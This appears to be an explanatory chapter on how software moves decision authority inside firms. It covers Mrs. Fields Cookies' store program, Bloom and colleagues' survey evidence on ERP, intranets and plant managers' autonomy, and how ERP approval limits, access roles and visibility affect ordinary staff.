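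## Mrs. Fields Cookies: store decisions written into software at headquarters

Golden Triangle and JHM used software to give headquarters a better view of decisions that other people made. In the mid-1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain that baked and sold cookies in shopping malls, went further by putting a program in its stores that worked out how much to bake. People at headquarters in Park City, Utah, wrote the program's rules.

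Debbi Fields opened the first shop in Palo Alto, California, in 1977, when she was 20. In an interview for Perishable Pundit's *Pundit's Pulse Of The Industry*, her husband, Randy Fields, remembered her refusing to open a second one because she couldn't be in both, and worrying that the staff wouldn't care as much about quality or know how much to make. Randy Fields, who had studied statistics and artificial intelligence, proposed finding out what the best manager did and building it into software for every store. This account is a little too simple. The second shop opened in 1979, and the chain had 70 stores by early 1983, according to *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc*, a history of the company. The software first ran a year or two later, when the problem was how to control a chain that already existed.

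Randy Fields built the system with Paul Quinn, the company's head of information systems, for two purposes (Power 2004, *Randy Fields*). It was meant to act as a "human Xerox machine" that would put Debbi Fields's expertise in every store, and to take over what Randy Fields called "administrivia", the paperwork, planning and forecasting that kept store managers away from their customers.

The program first ran on Tandy TRS-80s, a cheap early personal computer. Stores later had IBM-compatible machines linked by modem to a larger computer in Park City. The program compared a store's current figures with its forecast and suggested changes to the baking schedule, allowing for local conditions such as special events. Timing mattered because the company gave away any cookie still unsold two hours after it left the oven. If the program expected a store to sell 120 cookies between eleven and noon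 and the store sold 80, the program could suggest a smaller batch for the next hour once those sales were in the computer.

### One day in a store

The company used the software for much more than baking. The table covers one day in a store, based on task lists from *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc* and from Park City Group, the software firm that grew out of the chain. "Probably" marks a guess about who made the final decision.

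| Step | What the program did | What the manager decided | What headquarters had already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Drew up the day's baking schedule | Whether to follow it | The recipes, and how past sales turn into a forecast |
| Staffing | Scheduled the crew | Probably swaps and absences | Probably how many staff a given level of sales justifies |
| Every hour | Suggested how much to bake next | How much went into the oven | How the program should react to a slow or busy hour |
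| Two hours after baking | Nothing | Nothing | Unsold cookies go to charity |
| Serving customers | Very little | How to run the counter and push sales | Standards of quality and service |
| Ordering supplies | Tracked stock and produced the order | Probably whether to correct it | Which ingredients to buy |
| Hiring | Helped interview applicants and ran skill tests | Probably whom to take on | What the interview and tests covered |
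| After closing | Handled payroll and accounts | Very little | Which figures to collect |

Store managers spent about five minutes an hour at the computer, plus 20 minutes before work and 20 minutes after. In a ten-hour day that comes to roughly an hour and a half.

### Making a decision and writing the rule that makes it

Deciding how many trays of milk-chocolate cookies one store should bake at noon settles a single case, while writing a rule for such decisions settles a whole class of cases in advance. In a small shop, the same person makes both the rule and the decision, usually without writing anything down. At Mrs. Fields, the manager still put the trays in the oven, but someone in Park City had set the method the program used to suggest how many to bake.

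The company had about 500 stores in 1988 and 14 kinds of cookie. If every store sold every kind and baked hourly for ten hours, the chain made roughly 70,000 decisions a day about how many cookies to bake. Neither Debbi Fields nor a large headquarters could have made them all individually, but a few people could write one rule that covered them all. Changing that rule would change the suggestions in every store at once, as with the spare-stock setting in the grocery example.

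A single rule can produce different answers in different stores. Randy Fields told Perishable Pundit that milk chocolate sold well on the West Coast and badly on the East Coast, and that one store might need four trays where another needed one. Because the program worked from each store's own figures, it could suit local taste better than a fixed plan from headquarters. Differences in what stores baked could therefore come entirely from the program, so they don't show that managers had much freedom.

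Firms delegate largely because local knowledge is hard to send to headquarters. The program weakened that reason, because hourly sales are easy to send and headquarters no longer needed the manager's memory of a typical Tuesday. However, a manager who knows that the school across the road closes early on Friday can use that knowledge only if the program has a place to enter it or the manager is free to ignore the suggestion. Whoever writes the rule therefore also decides which local knowledge can affect decisions, and firms face the same issue when they set limits for AI agents.

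### Few layers and close control

By September 1986 the chain had 350 stores, all company-owned, and more than 3,000 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. In 1988 it had about 130 people at headquarters, or roughly one for every four stores. District managers and regional directors stood between the store managers and Debbi Fields, but a 1987 *Inc.* article by Tom Richman, quoted in *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc*, reported that the hierarchy "feels almost flat".

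In most chains, the managers between the stores and headquarters collect figures, pass on instructions and check that the stores follow them. The software took over much of this work. Stores sent their sales figures directly to Park City, and the baking plan reached every store manager without a district manager having to explain it. Park City Group claims the system cut administrative paperwork for district and regional managers by 60% to 70%. Store managers could also email Debbi Fields. She told the Los Angeles Times that a manager with an idea didn't "have to talk to Mary, Joe, Bob and Mark to get to me".

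Aghion and Tirole point out that a wide span of control usually shifts real authority downward. At Mrs. Fields, however, the software's rules settled routine questions before anyone had to propose an answer, and its figures showed headquarters which stores needed attention. Debbi Fields could therefore supervise more stores without giving their managers more say over baking.

Debbi Fields still inspected stores in person for anything the figures couldn't show. According to the biographical entry *Fields, Debbi*, she toured the stores and sometimes closed one for the day because its cookies weren't soft and chewy enough.

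Taco Bell shows how a company can try to make store decisions at headquarters without software. According to John Martin, who became chief executive in 1983, the company he took over had several layers of managers, each mainly watching the one below, and so many handbooks that some existed only to interpret others (quoted in Flagg, 1993, *A Ringing Success*). A handbook is also a set of rules written at headquarters, but a restaurant manager has to work out how those rules apply on a busy Friday, and supervisors have to check the manager's work.

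Taco Bell later built its own software. In 1988 it cut the price of six core items to 59 cents and had to run its restaurants more cheaply. *An Integrated Labor-Management System for Taco Bell* describes models that forecast how many customers would arrive and simulated how much labour a restaurant would need to meet the company's service standard. Mrs. Fields had started instead from one person's way of running a shop. Taco Bell's method is easier to check, since anyone can compare the forecast with the queue. Both companies settled in advance most of what a manager might have decided on the spot.

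### Freed from paperwork, or carrying out instructions?

The Mrs. Fields system became a model for other retailers. *Starbucks*, a business-school case by Allen (1995), describes it as perhaps the greatest source of ideas for retail automation. Admirers thought the system gave managers time to sell. A less flattering view is that it took away the interesting part of the job and left managers to carry out a plan written elsewhere.

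The evidence that the software freed managers comes mostly from the company. Randy Fields describes the baking plans as suggestions, and in 1986 Debbi Fields said that much of a store's daily operation came down to "judgment calls". The hour and a half a day at the computer was probably less than managers would have spent doing the forecasts, schedules, orders and accounts by hand, though nobody seems to have timed that work before the software came in. Park City Group concludes from its paperwork figure that store managers were free to concentrate on sales, but the figure covers district and regional managers.

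The evidence for the other view also comes from Randy Fields. He told Perishable Pundit that how much to put out is a mathematical question that "shouldn't be delegated to the person in charge of customer service". In 2004 he told Power that the objective of such software "isn't to support managers, but to eliminate them". He compared it to a thermostat, which responds to the temperature without waiting for a person's instructions. He thought district managers were the weakest link in retailing, and wanted machines to make their routine decisions while they became coaches and auditors of many more stores. These statements are better evidence of what he wanted than of what happened in the 1980s, because he made them years later, when he was selling software to supermarkets and talking mostly about the future.

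The word "suggestions" implies that managers could depart from the plan, but headquarters was watching. By 1986 it was tracking each store's daily sales and staffing, and by 1993, SUCCESS (1993) reported, it could see how many cookies or muffins a store had prepared each hour. A manager who ran out after following the program could blame the forecast, but one who had baked less than it suggested would have to explain that decision. This gave cautious managers a reason to comply even if nobody insisted. Unlike later studies of overrides, none of these accounts reports how often managers departed from the plan.

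Managers probably gained time and lost real authority over quantities, since the quickest way to save them the work of calculating an order was to calculate it for them. They kept more say over how to treat customers, which Randy Fields regarded as the important part of the job.

### The bakery chain and the debts

In 1987 Mrs. Fields paid PepsiCo $15 million for La Petite Boulangerie, a chain of 119 French bakery and sandwich shops. Randy Fields used specially written software to help cut the chain's administrative staff from 53 to three in four weeks. Some of those people had presumably been doing work that the staff in Park City already did for the cookie stores, so the software can't account for all 50 job cuts.

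The company then began turning its cookie shops into full bakeries. In 1988 it lost $19 million and closed 85 of its 500 stores. Randy Fields admitted that the change had been difficult.

The software may have reached a limit. Its rules began as a copy of how Debbi Fields ran a cookie shop, and she had no comparable experience with sandwiches. A bakery also sells fewer of each item, so one unusual customer can throw off the forecast. Randy Fields disagrees, saying that the same technology ran bakeries with hundreds of products and that ingredients and seasons complicated the cookie business too. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the 1988 loss doesn't refute him, because the published figures don't separate the bakeries' results from those of the cookie stores.

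The causes of the company's later collapse are clearer, and most had little to do with forecasting cookie sales. It opened 225 stores between 1985 and 1988, many at rents they couldn't cover. Most were in malls, which the recession of the early 1990s hit hard. The Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993) reports that the company lost $3.4 million before tax in 1991, but that other costs, largely from expansion, brought the total loss to $87.2 million. In February 1993 it agreed to give its lenders 79.1% of the company in exchange for writing off $46 million of debt, and Debbi Fields stepped down as president and chief executive.

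The founders decided on leases, acquisitions and the pace of expansion themselves, and the store software didn't cover those decisions. It may still have encouraged expansion indirectly, because a company has one less reason to stop opening stores if each new one needs little extra supervision.

Debbi Fields's reluctance to give up control probably did harm as well. For years she refused to sell franchises, which let an independent owner run a store under the company's name for a fee, because she feared that owners would lower quality. Don Boroian, a franchising consultant, later argued that a chain expanding so fast through malls couldn't supervise its stores closely enough. His argument directly challenges the idea behind the software, though he also advised companies to franchise.

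The founders began to share control in 1989, when Debbi Fields handed much of the management of the cookie stores to a director of operations. The company started franchising about two years later, and by 1993 it was replacing the employed managers of 250 stores with franchisees.

Michael Zreik, an early franchisee, bought a store in West Covina, California, in 1992 and doubled its sales. He delivered trays of samples to local businesses every week, and a bank ordered $1,000 worth of cookies. "An employee isn't going to do that kind of marketing," he told SUCCESS. This suggests that freeing managers' time doesn't by itself give them a reason to spend it on selling, although one successful owner in an article about franchising is weak evidence.

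Franchisees also used the software. Sales rose 17% in the franchised stores that used it, according to the magazine, but the company was franchising its marginal stores, where sales might have recovered under any new owner. Zreik could set his own rules for the staff and look for customers wherever he liked, but for franchisees on the system, the program still projected how much to bake in the next hour, and the company could still see how much they had baked.

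## ERP and plant managers' autonomy in the United States and Europe

At Golden Triangle and Mrs. Fields, new software strengthened headquarters, but two companies can't show whether that is the usual result. In a 2014 study, Bloom and colleagues looked for a general pattern among about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, new products and sales in firms that used ERP, and less say in firms with an intranet, a private network that links a company's sites.

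ERP accounted for nearly a third of large American companies' spending on application software in 2006. Golden Triangle's experience with a shared database suggests that ERP would reduce plant managers' freedom.

### Knowing the answer or asking for it

The reason for expecting ERP and intranets to have opposite effects comes from Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), which treats a hierarchy as a way of dividing knowledge among people. Whoever makes a decision must know enough to solve the problem, and acquiring that knowledge takes time and effort. Many problems are rare, so teaching everyone to solve all of them would be wasteful. A firm does better if the people on the spot learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up to a specialist, who can answer the same rare question for many people. Managers call this "management by exception".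 In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers draft the routine documents and partners deal with the difficult points.

Each question also takes up some of the specialist's time. If knowledge becomes easier to acquire, people lower in the firm should learn more and settle more problems themselves, but if asking becomes easier, they should learn less and refer more problems to specialists.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with two jobs. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant capital could decide almost anything, including matters of war and peace, because consulting the government at home took so long. Once communication became easier, ministers at home made the decisions and the ambassador mostly announced them. A nurse, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because medical information is easy to look up.

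### A worked example

Suppose a plant manager's problems run along a scale from 0 to 1, with the most common at 0 and the rarest at 1. A worn-out drill might be near 0 and a fire at an important supplier near 1. The manager learns to handle everything up to some point *z* and refers the rest to headquarters. Learning costs *a·z*. Since most problems are common ones, suppose that the share left over for headquarters is (1 − *z*)². If the manager referred every problem, the answers would cost the firm *r*, which is the time they would take multiplied by what a headquarters specialist costs in salary and training. The total cost is

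*a·z* + *r*·(1 − *z*)²

Let *a* and *r* both be 0.4, as fractions of the value of the plant's output. Learning the first tenth of the scale costs 0.04 and covers 19% of all problems, which saves 0.076 in referrals. Each further tenth costs the same but covers fewer problems. The tenth from 0.4 to 0.5 covers 11% and saves 0.044, slightly more than it costs. The next covers 9% and saves only 0.036, so the manager should stop at 0.5. In general, the best stopping point is where the cost of learning a little more, *a*, equals the referrals it saves, 2*r*(1 − *z*). That gives

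*z* = 1 − *a*/(2*r*)

provided *a* is less than 2*r*. If learning costs more than that, the manager should refer everything.

| | *a* | *r* | Best *z* | Settled at the plant | Referred to headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 75% | 25% |
| Knowledge gets cheaper | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 94% | 6% |
| Asking gets cheaper | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 56% | 44% |
| Both costs halve | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 75% | 25% |

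Both kinds of technology lower the firm's total cost, from 0.30 to 0.175 when knowledge gets cheaper and to about 0.27 when asking gets cheaper. In this model, an intranet lets the firm get good answers to the plant while teaching the manager less, so centralizing after installing one is neither a mistake nor a power grab.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects who decides, so a technology that cuts both in proportion leaves authority where it was, as the last row shows. Bloom and colleagues made no prediction about the number of computers per employee, which many earlier studies had used to measure technology, because a computer makes it easier both to look things up and to ask someone else.

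Spans of control also change. In the example, when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, plants ask a quarter as many questions, so one specialist can serve four times as many plants. When asking becomes easier, each question takes less time but plants ask more of them, so the specialist's span can rise or fall. Here each question takes a quarter less time but plants ask 78% more of them, so the specialist can serve fewer plants than before.

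The formula for the share of referrals is specific to the example. Bloom and colleagues assume only that people learn the most common problems first. They apply the same reasoning to plant managers, who can ask headquarters, and to production workers, who can ask the plant manager.

In this model, everyone has the same goals for the firm, and a plant manager refers a purchase to headquarters because the manager doesn't know whether it is a good idea. In Aghion and Tirole's model, and in most companies, the manager may already know this and still need approval.

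### Which software makes what cheaper

Bloom and colleagues use the example of a car exhaust factory to explain why ERP should make knowledge easier to get. A fire shuts down the factory's filter supplier. With ERP, the plant manager can look up the filters in stock, the half-finished work and the outstanding orders, and see which customers are most at risk. The manager can then save the filters for the most urgent orders, pause the others and find another supplier without asking headquarters.

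An intranet makes it easier for a plant to consult headquarters. Before companies had one, plants had to send documents by fax or post, so headquarters left daily decisions to them. Over a fast private line, experienced managers at headquarters can notice an odd pattern in a plant's output, recognize a fault and recommend what to do.

The equivalent of ERP for production workers is computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM), software for designing a part and programming the machines that cut it. Engineers from headquarters used to mock up a new exhaust pipe and travel to the factory to supervise the trial run. With CAD/CAM, the production team can do much of that work itself, with less help from the engineers and the plant manager.

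### The plants and their software

In the summer of 2006, 51 interviewers surveyed more than 4,000 manufacturing firms in Europe, the United States and Asia by telephone. They spoke to plant managers for 45 minutes on average. The interviewers didn't know how well each firm was doing, and the managers didn't know that their answers were being scored. Of the firms contacted, 45% took part and 17% refused. When the survey ended, the rest were still scheduling an interview.

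Besides asking about investment and hiring, the interviewers asked where the firm decided on new products and how much of its sales and marketing the plant handled. Because the answers were on different scales, the researchers converted each into standard deviations above or below the average and combined the four into one index of autonomy. The interviewers also asked whether managers or workers set the pace of work, which of them assigned tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

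Bloom and colleagues got their software records from Harte-Hanks, a marketing company that surveyed business sites about their computers and sold the answers to firms such as IBM and Cisco. The buyers' sales staff would soon notice errors, and Harte-Hanks gave refunds on samples with error rates above 5%. Because these records were separate from the survey of plant managers, a manager who exaggerated his own importance couldn't also have exaggerated how much ERP the firm had.

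The researchers could match about 950 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Half of the plants had 153 employees or fewer. Weighted by employment, ERP covered 34% of the average firm's sites and intranets 36%.

### What they found

Bloom and colleagues compared plants in the same country and industry, controlling for firm and plant size, the share of staff with degrees, whether the firm was a multinational, and which interviewer made the call. The table compares firms that had the software throughout with firms that had none.

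| Software | Outcome | Estimated difference | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager's autonomy | 0.19 standard deviations higher | Yes |
| Intranet | Plant manager's autonomy | 0.19 standard deviations lower | Yes |
| CAD/CAM | Chance that workers mostly set their own pace and tasks | 10 percentage points higher | Yes |
| Intranet | Chance that workers mostly set their own pace and tasks | 4 percentage points lower | No |
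| CAD/CAM | People reporting to the plant manager | About 28% more | Yes |
| Intranet | People reporting to the plant manager | About 2% fewer | No |

The results for ERP and intranets match the model's predictions. The number of computers per employee made no clear difference to plant managers' autonomy, which also fits the model. But the margins of error are wide. The data are consistent with an ERP effect anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.36 standard deviations, and with an equally wide range of negative effects for intranets.

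The CAD/CAM results are less reliable. Workers mostly set both their pace and their tasks in only about 8% of plants, so a rise of ten points would more than double that share. But Harte-Hanks recorded CAD/CAM in only 3% of the sample, the equivalent of about 18 firms. That seems very low for manufacturers in 2006 and suggests that Harte-Hanks missed many users.

An extended version of the model predicts that if ERP gives plant managers better answers, workers will ask them more questions. Workers should then have less autonomy, and managers should have time for fewer direct reports. But the estimates for workers' autonomy and the number of direct reports were both small and positive. The researchers also expected ERP to let headquarters supervise more plants, and firms with ERP were more likely to have several plants. This is weak support, because a firm with several plants also has more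 reason to buy a system that combines their records.

### How large the effect is

A rise of 0.19 standard deviations in plant managers' autonomy would move a plant from the middle of a hundred-plant ranking past seven or eight others. To judge the effect of a realistic change, Bloom and colleagues considered a 60% increase in ERP use, roughly how far Europe lagged behind the United States in computing equipment per hour worked in the early 2000s. That would add about 20 percentage points to ERP's coverage and raise the average plant manager's autonomy by 0.038 standard deviations.

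They call this effect substantial because it equals what they would expect from a 38% rise in the share of employees who are graduates, for example from 10% to about 14%. In American firms, that share rose by only 24% in the 1990s. But the comparison is equally consistent with graduates making little difference to plant managers' autonomy. The effect would move a plant in the middle of the autonomy ranking past only one or two plants in a hundred.

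The same spread of intranets would lower autonomy by about 0.040 standard deviations, almost exactly cancelling the effect of ERP. This limits what the study implies about modern companies, most of which probably have both. An ERP system that reaches the plants over a fast network makes it easier for plant managers to find information themselves, but also easier to ask their superiors.

### The distance from Walldorf

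Firms choose their software, so ERP and autonomy could be linked even if ERP doesn't cause the autonomy. For example, firms that trust their plant managers may also be quicker to give them good tools. To deal with this, economists look for an instrument, which is something that affects whether a firm gets the software but has no other connection with how it makes decisions.

SAP, the largest seller of ERP, was founded in Walldorf, Germany, in 1972 and still has its headquarters there. Firms near an innovator tend to hear about a new product sooner and can learn from neighbours who already use it. Bloom and colleagues therefore used a firm's distance from Walldorf as their instrument. They excluded Britain and the United States, because the sea makes distance harder to interpret, and subsidiaries of multinationals, leaving a sample of 161 firms.

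A firm twice as far from Walldorf was about 16 percentage points less likely to have ERP. (The paper gives 24%, which is the figure for a distance about 2.7 times as long.) Plant managers at more distant firms also had less autonomy. From these two results, Bloom and colleagues estimated that ERP raised autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations, about ten times the estimate from the simple comparison. The plausible range is about 0.3 to 3.4.

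An effect of 1.9 standard deviations would take a plant from the middle of the ranking to the top 3%, which seems too large for a database to cause. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison understated ERP's effect, either because the software records contained errors or because decentralized firms find it difficult to agree on one system. A weak instrument may instead have inflated the later estimate. When distance explains only a little of who has ERP, even a slight link between distance and autonomy that doesn't run through ERP can greatly inflate the result. The instrument falls below the level economists look for on the usual statistical test, though it does better at predicting the use of SAP's own software.

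Distance might also be connected with autonomy through trust. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, used data on almost 4,000 firms from the wider survey and found that firms based in high-trust regions delegate more. In Italy, the north is nearer to Walldorf than the south and, in most surveys, more trusting. The ERP study's checks showed that distance didn't predict intranets, computers per employee, skills or firm size, but they didn't cover trust. The simple comparison is safer here because the ERP result held among plants in the same region.

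For intranets, the researchers used a different instrument, the price of private data lines. These lines cost more in some countries, such as Poland, than in others, such as Sweden, because governments had opened their telephone markets to competition at different speeds. High prices should hold back intranets most in the industries that rely on them most. They did, and in those industries plant managers had more autonomy where lines were expensive. The estimated effect of intranets was again very large, at −2.8 standard deviations, but too imprecise to rule out zero with much confidence. When the researchers used both instruments together, ERP's effect was 1.5 standard deviations, and the estimate for intranets could easily have been chance.

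Bloom and colleagues say that using instruments strengthens their results. The instrumented estimates do support the direction of the effects, especially for ERP, but the 0.19 from the simple comparison is a more credible estimate of their size.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Economists have other theories of how technology affects decision authority, and Bloom and colleagues compare their predictions with the results:

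| Theory | Effect of ERP on plant managers' autonomy | Effect of intranets |
|---|---|---|
| Technology makes knowledge or questions cheaper | More | Less |
| Technology helps plants coordinate with one another | More | More |
| Technology gives headquarters better information | Less | Less |
| **What the data show** | **More** | **Less** |

According to the coordination theory, a shared database gives plants a common language, so they can sort out a shortage without going through headquarters, and an intranet should help them in the same way. Coordination should matter more in multinationals, firms in several industries, and plants located away from headquarters, but the effects of ERP and intranets weren't reliably different in any of these groups. The theory that software automates the simplest tasks doesn't fit the findings either, since it implies that people at the lower levels would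 have fewer decisions left.

The theory that headquarters gains information is harder to dismiss than the table suggests, because better measurement can move decisions either way, as Jensen and Meckling's theory allows. Headquarters can delegate more safely when it has figures on a plant's results, and can step in more easily when it has figures on how the manager works. So if ERP mostly reports results and an intranet mostly lets headquarters watch the work, this theory predicts the same pattern as Garicano's. Bloom and colleagues had no clear view on which kind of monitoring each technology helps. They checked whether accounting for managers' bonuses and pay rises on promotion changed the results, and it barely did. But headquarters can act on a plant's results without a bonus scheme, since it can also replace the manager.

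The results could also arise without the software affecting autonomy. A headquarters that already makes most of the decisions needs a fast way to send them to its plants, which would link intranets with low autonomy. A firm that leaves its plants alone may need ERP to add up their accounts, which would link ERP with high autonomy. The researchers argue that a single hidden factor is unlikely to explain both the higher autonomy with ERP and the lower autonomy with intranets. They are probably right, but two separate factors could produce the same results.

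One such factor, how decentralized a firm already is, might bias the comparison against their finding. *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms* (McElheran 2014) found that firms delegate IT purchasing decisions more where local adaptation is valuable, where local managers know more, and where the firm's businesses are more varied. Plants that buy their own systems are unlikely to settle on one company-wide ERP system, so decentralized firms may be slower to adopt ERP. In that case, the simple comparison would understate how much autonomy ERP brings. This fits with Pinsonneault and Kraemer's emphasis on who controls computing, which the survey of plant managers didn't measure.

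The study measured autonomy only once at nearly every plant, after the software records were taken, so it compares different firms and doesn't follow any of them through the change. Interviews at each plant before and after it installed the software would settle more of the question.

### Does ERP really make knowledge cheaper?

The argument also depends on classifying ERP as a technology for getting information rather than for communicating. To check this, Bloom and colleagues had questions added to a 2008 survey of IT managers at 431 medium-sized German and Polish manufacturers. Most agreed that their ERP system gave managers more and better information, with an average answer of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only about a third agreed that it helped top management communicate information and directives to employees faster, with an average answer of 2.8.

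This is useful evidence that ERP does more than carry messages, but the questions don't quite match the model. They were about instructions passing down from managers to employees, while the cost that matters in the model is that of sending a problem up and getting an answer back. IT managers may also know what a system is for better than they know how a plant manager uses it when things go wrong.

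The IT managers thought ERP informed top managers about as much as middle managers. In Garicano's model, the plant would still settle more problems itself. If ERP halves the cost of learning at both levels, the cost of answering a question falls by less than half, because headquarters still has to pay its specialists' salaries. Asking headquarters therefore becomes more expensive relative to learning.

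But headquarters in the model only responds to questions, whereas Golden Triangle's corporate accountants could look into a division's affairs unasked. ERP's shared records make this easy.

### What the plant managers' answers leave out

Plant managers are a reasonable source on whether they can hire someone without permission, and their answers seem to reflect real differences in autonomy. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) found that firms that had delegated more to plant managers before the Great Recession did better afterwards in the industries it hit hardest. Managers may still overstate their freedom, and one who got used to an approval screen years ago may no longer think of it as a limit.

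A larger problem is that the survey's index of autonomy covers important decisions about investment, hiring, new products and sales, but not ordering materials, scheduling production, recording stock or approving invoices, where ERP is most detailed. If a plant manager gained the right to buy a $50,000 machine but lost the freedom to order bolts from a local supplier, the index would record only the gain. Mrs. Fields's store managers would probably have scored quite well on hiring, despite the baking program.

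The survey's findings about large decisions and the field studies' findings about small ones, which often showed tighter control over routine work, could therefore both be right. The survey left out firms where the chief executive ran the plant. It covered companies with 50 to 5,000 employees, so it can't show whether its findings would hold for the very large corporations that bought ERP first.

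### Earlier and related studies

Other economists had already linked computers with decentralization, though mostly for workers rather than plant managers. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that American firms that used more IT tended to have broader jobs for line workers, more decentralized decisions and more self-managing teams. They describe IT, this style of organization and skilled staff as complements, meaning each is worth more to a firm that has the others. Managers in their survey believed that IT had increased workers' autonomy.

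This doesn't show that computers cause firms to delegate. A firm that already has self-managing teams might buy more computers because its teams can use them well. Bloom and colleagues took their two questions about pace and tasks from this earlier survey. In their data, too, workers had somewhat more say in plants with more computers per employee, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

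Research that doesn't involve software also supports the knowledge-based account of hierarchy. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, found that French manufacturers which grow substantially add a layer of management and then pay lower average wages in every layer they already had. Garicano's model predicts this, because people who can consult another level of specialists need to know less, and firms pay them less. This evidence is indirect, since pay can fall for other reasons, such as hiring younger staff. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, review the early tests and conclude that they confirm many of the theory's main predictions, though both helped to develop the theory.

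Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2007), in *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm*, most directly challenge the idea that information decentralizes decisions. In their model, a local manager knows more than headquarters about a new technology but may use that advantage to suit himself. Headquarters lets him decide while it knows little, and takes the decision back once it can learn enough from public information. So firms should delegate more when there is less experience to learn from. They found that French and British firms in the 1990s were more decentralized if they were younger, closer to the technological frontier, or in industries where firms differ more from one another.

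The two models differ on the effect of information because the plant manager receives it in Garicano's model and headquarters receives it in this one. ERP informs both, and the 2006 survey suggests that informing plant managers had a slightly stronger effect than informing headquarters on decisions about investment, hiring, new products and sales.

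## ERP in daily use: standard processes, access rights and workarounds

The survey of manufacturers linked ERP with more autonomy for plant managers, but it did not cover the tasks most people use an ERP system for, such as ordering, stock records and invoices. Researchers who studied those users mostly describe closer control of their work and some ingenious ways around it.

### A package with its own logic

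Davenport (1998) warned in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System* that such a system "imposes its own logic" on a company's strategy, organization and culture. Companies used to decide how they wanted to work and then buy or write software to suit. With ERP they often had to change the business to suit the software, because the vendor had built the package around its own idea of best practice and customers could adjust it only within limits. SAP's R/3 had more than 3,000 configuration tables, in which a company chose, for example, how to value its inventory. Dell spent more than a year going through them and found that the system didn't fit its new, decentralized way of managing.

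An ERP system could also remove choices that weren't in its tables. One company occasionally sent its most important customers goods that it had already allocated to someone else. Its ERP system didn't allow this, so whoever used to decide which customer could wait lost that authority. Quite possibly nobody at headquarters had intended this.

Other executives bought ERP for its effect on authority. One at a semiconductor company planned to use SAP "as a battering ram to make our culture less autonomous". Union Carbide's project leaders instead planned to give junior managers, workers and even customers much broader access to operating information. Davenport thought the software could serve either aim, since it spreads information widely while centralizing control over how people record it. His examples are better evidence of what executives intended than of what happened, because many of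 the projects, including Union Carbide's, were unfinished.

### One purchase order

An ERP system affects authority mostly through ordinary features of its screens and settings, and a purchase order involves nearly all of them. The plant in this example is invented, but the features are common.

Two bearings fail on a conveyor. Before the firm had ERP, the maintenance supervisor would phone a local dealer who knew the machine, agree on a price of $900 each and send someone to fetch them. The plant manager had to sign for every purchase, but did so later that week.

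With ERP, the supervisor fills in a request on a screen. The program won't accept it without a part number, a delivery date and a cost centre, which is the budget that will pay. She chooses a supplier from a list, and the local dealer isn't on it because headquarters has a contract with a national distributor. Her approval limit is $1,000, so the program sends the $1,800 order to the plant manager, whose limit is $10,000. When the bearings arrive, a storekeeper has to record them, because the supervisor's role in the system lets her order goods but not receive them. The accounts department pays once the order, the receipt and the invoice match. The system records who made each entry and when.

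| Question | Who settled it before | Who settles it with ERP |
|---|---|---|
| Which supplier to use | The supervisor | Headquarters, through the supplier list |
| Whether to buy first and do the paperwork later | The supervisor | Headquarters, through the rule that accounts pays only against an order |
| How to describe the purchase | The supervisor, in her own words | Whoever designed the codes |
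| Whether to spend $1,800 | In effect the supervisor, since the plant manager signed afterwards | The plant manager, before the order goes out |
| Whether to spend $600 | In effect the supervisor, subject to a signature | The supervisor alone |
| Whether to borrow a bearing from another plant | Nobody, because nobody could see the other plant's stock | The supervisor, who can look it up |

The process template is the fixed sequence of steps the firm uses as its standard way of buying things. *Deconstructing information packages* argues that ERP treats an organization as a series of transactions and human work as following procedures. The dealer's knowledge of the conveyor and willingness to open on a Sunday aren't part of any transaction, so the screen has no field for them.

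Under role-based access, the firm attaches permissions to a role, such as maintenance supervisor, and then assigns people to roles. In the old plant, an experienced storekeeper might have ordered the bearings while the supervisor was away, but now can't without the role. Separating the roles makes it harder for one person to order from a friend's company and then sign for goods that never arrive.

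Approval limits are numbers in a configuration table. If headquarters cuts the supervisors' limit from $1,000 to $500, plant managers take over approving purchases between those amounts, although nobody's job description has changed. But if the managers are too busy to read the extra orders, they gain only formal authority.

### Who can see the work

A Singapore hospital for women and children adopted ERP in 1999, mainly because its 13-year-old system couldn't handle dates after 1999. *A Contingency Analysis of Post-Bureaucratic Controls in IT-Related Change* (Tang, Soh and colleagues, 2000) reports early interviews there. *Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems as a technology of power* (Sia, Tang and colleagues, 2002) gives fuller results from what is almost certainly the same hospital. For the 2002 study, the researchers began collecting data seven months after the installation, interviewed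 23 people and surveyed more than 200 users.

Both papers examine whether ERP empowers employees by giving them more decisions to make or subjects them to "panoptic control". The term comes from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Similarly, employees who know that others can check the quality and timing of their ERP entries start to police themselves.

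The system increased surveillance at the hospital but did little to empower staff. Of 28 key users in Tang and colleagues' tally, 17 described work as more visible or easier to track, and two described the opposite. Three said staff had gained discretion, and three said they had not. Managers who used to ask the computing department for performance reports could now look at the figures themselves, and colleagues could use the log to find out who had made an error. Nobody had planned this. The project team was short of time and money and concentrated on keeping the hospital running, and users discovered by experimenting how much they could see.

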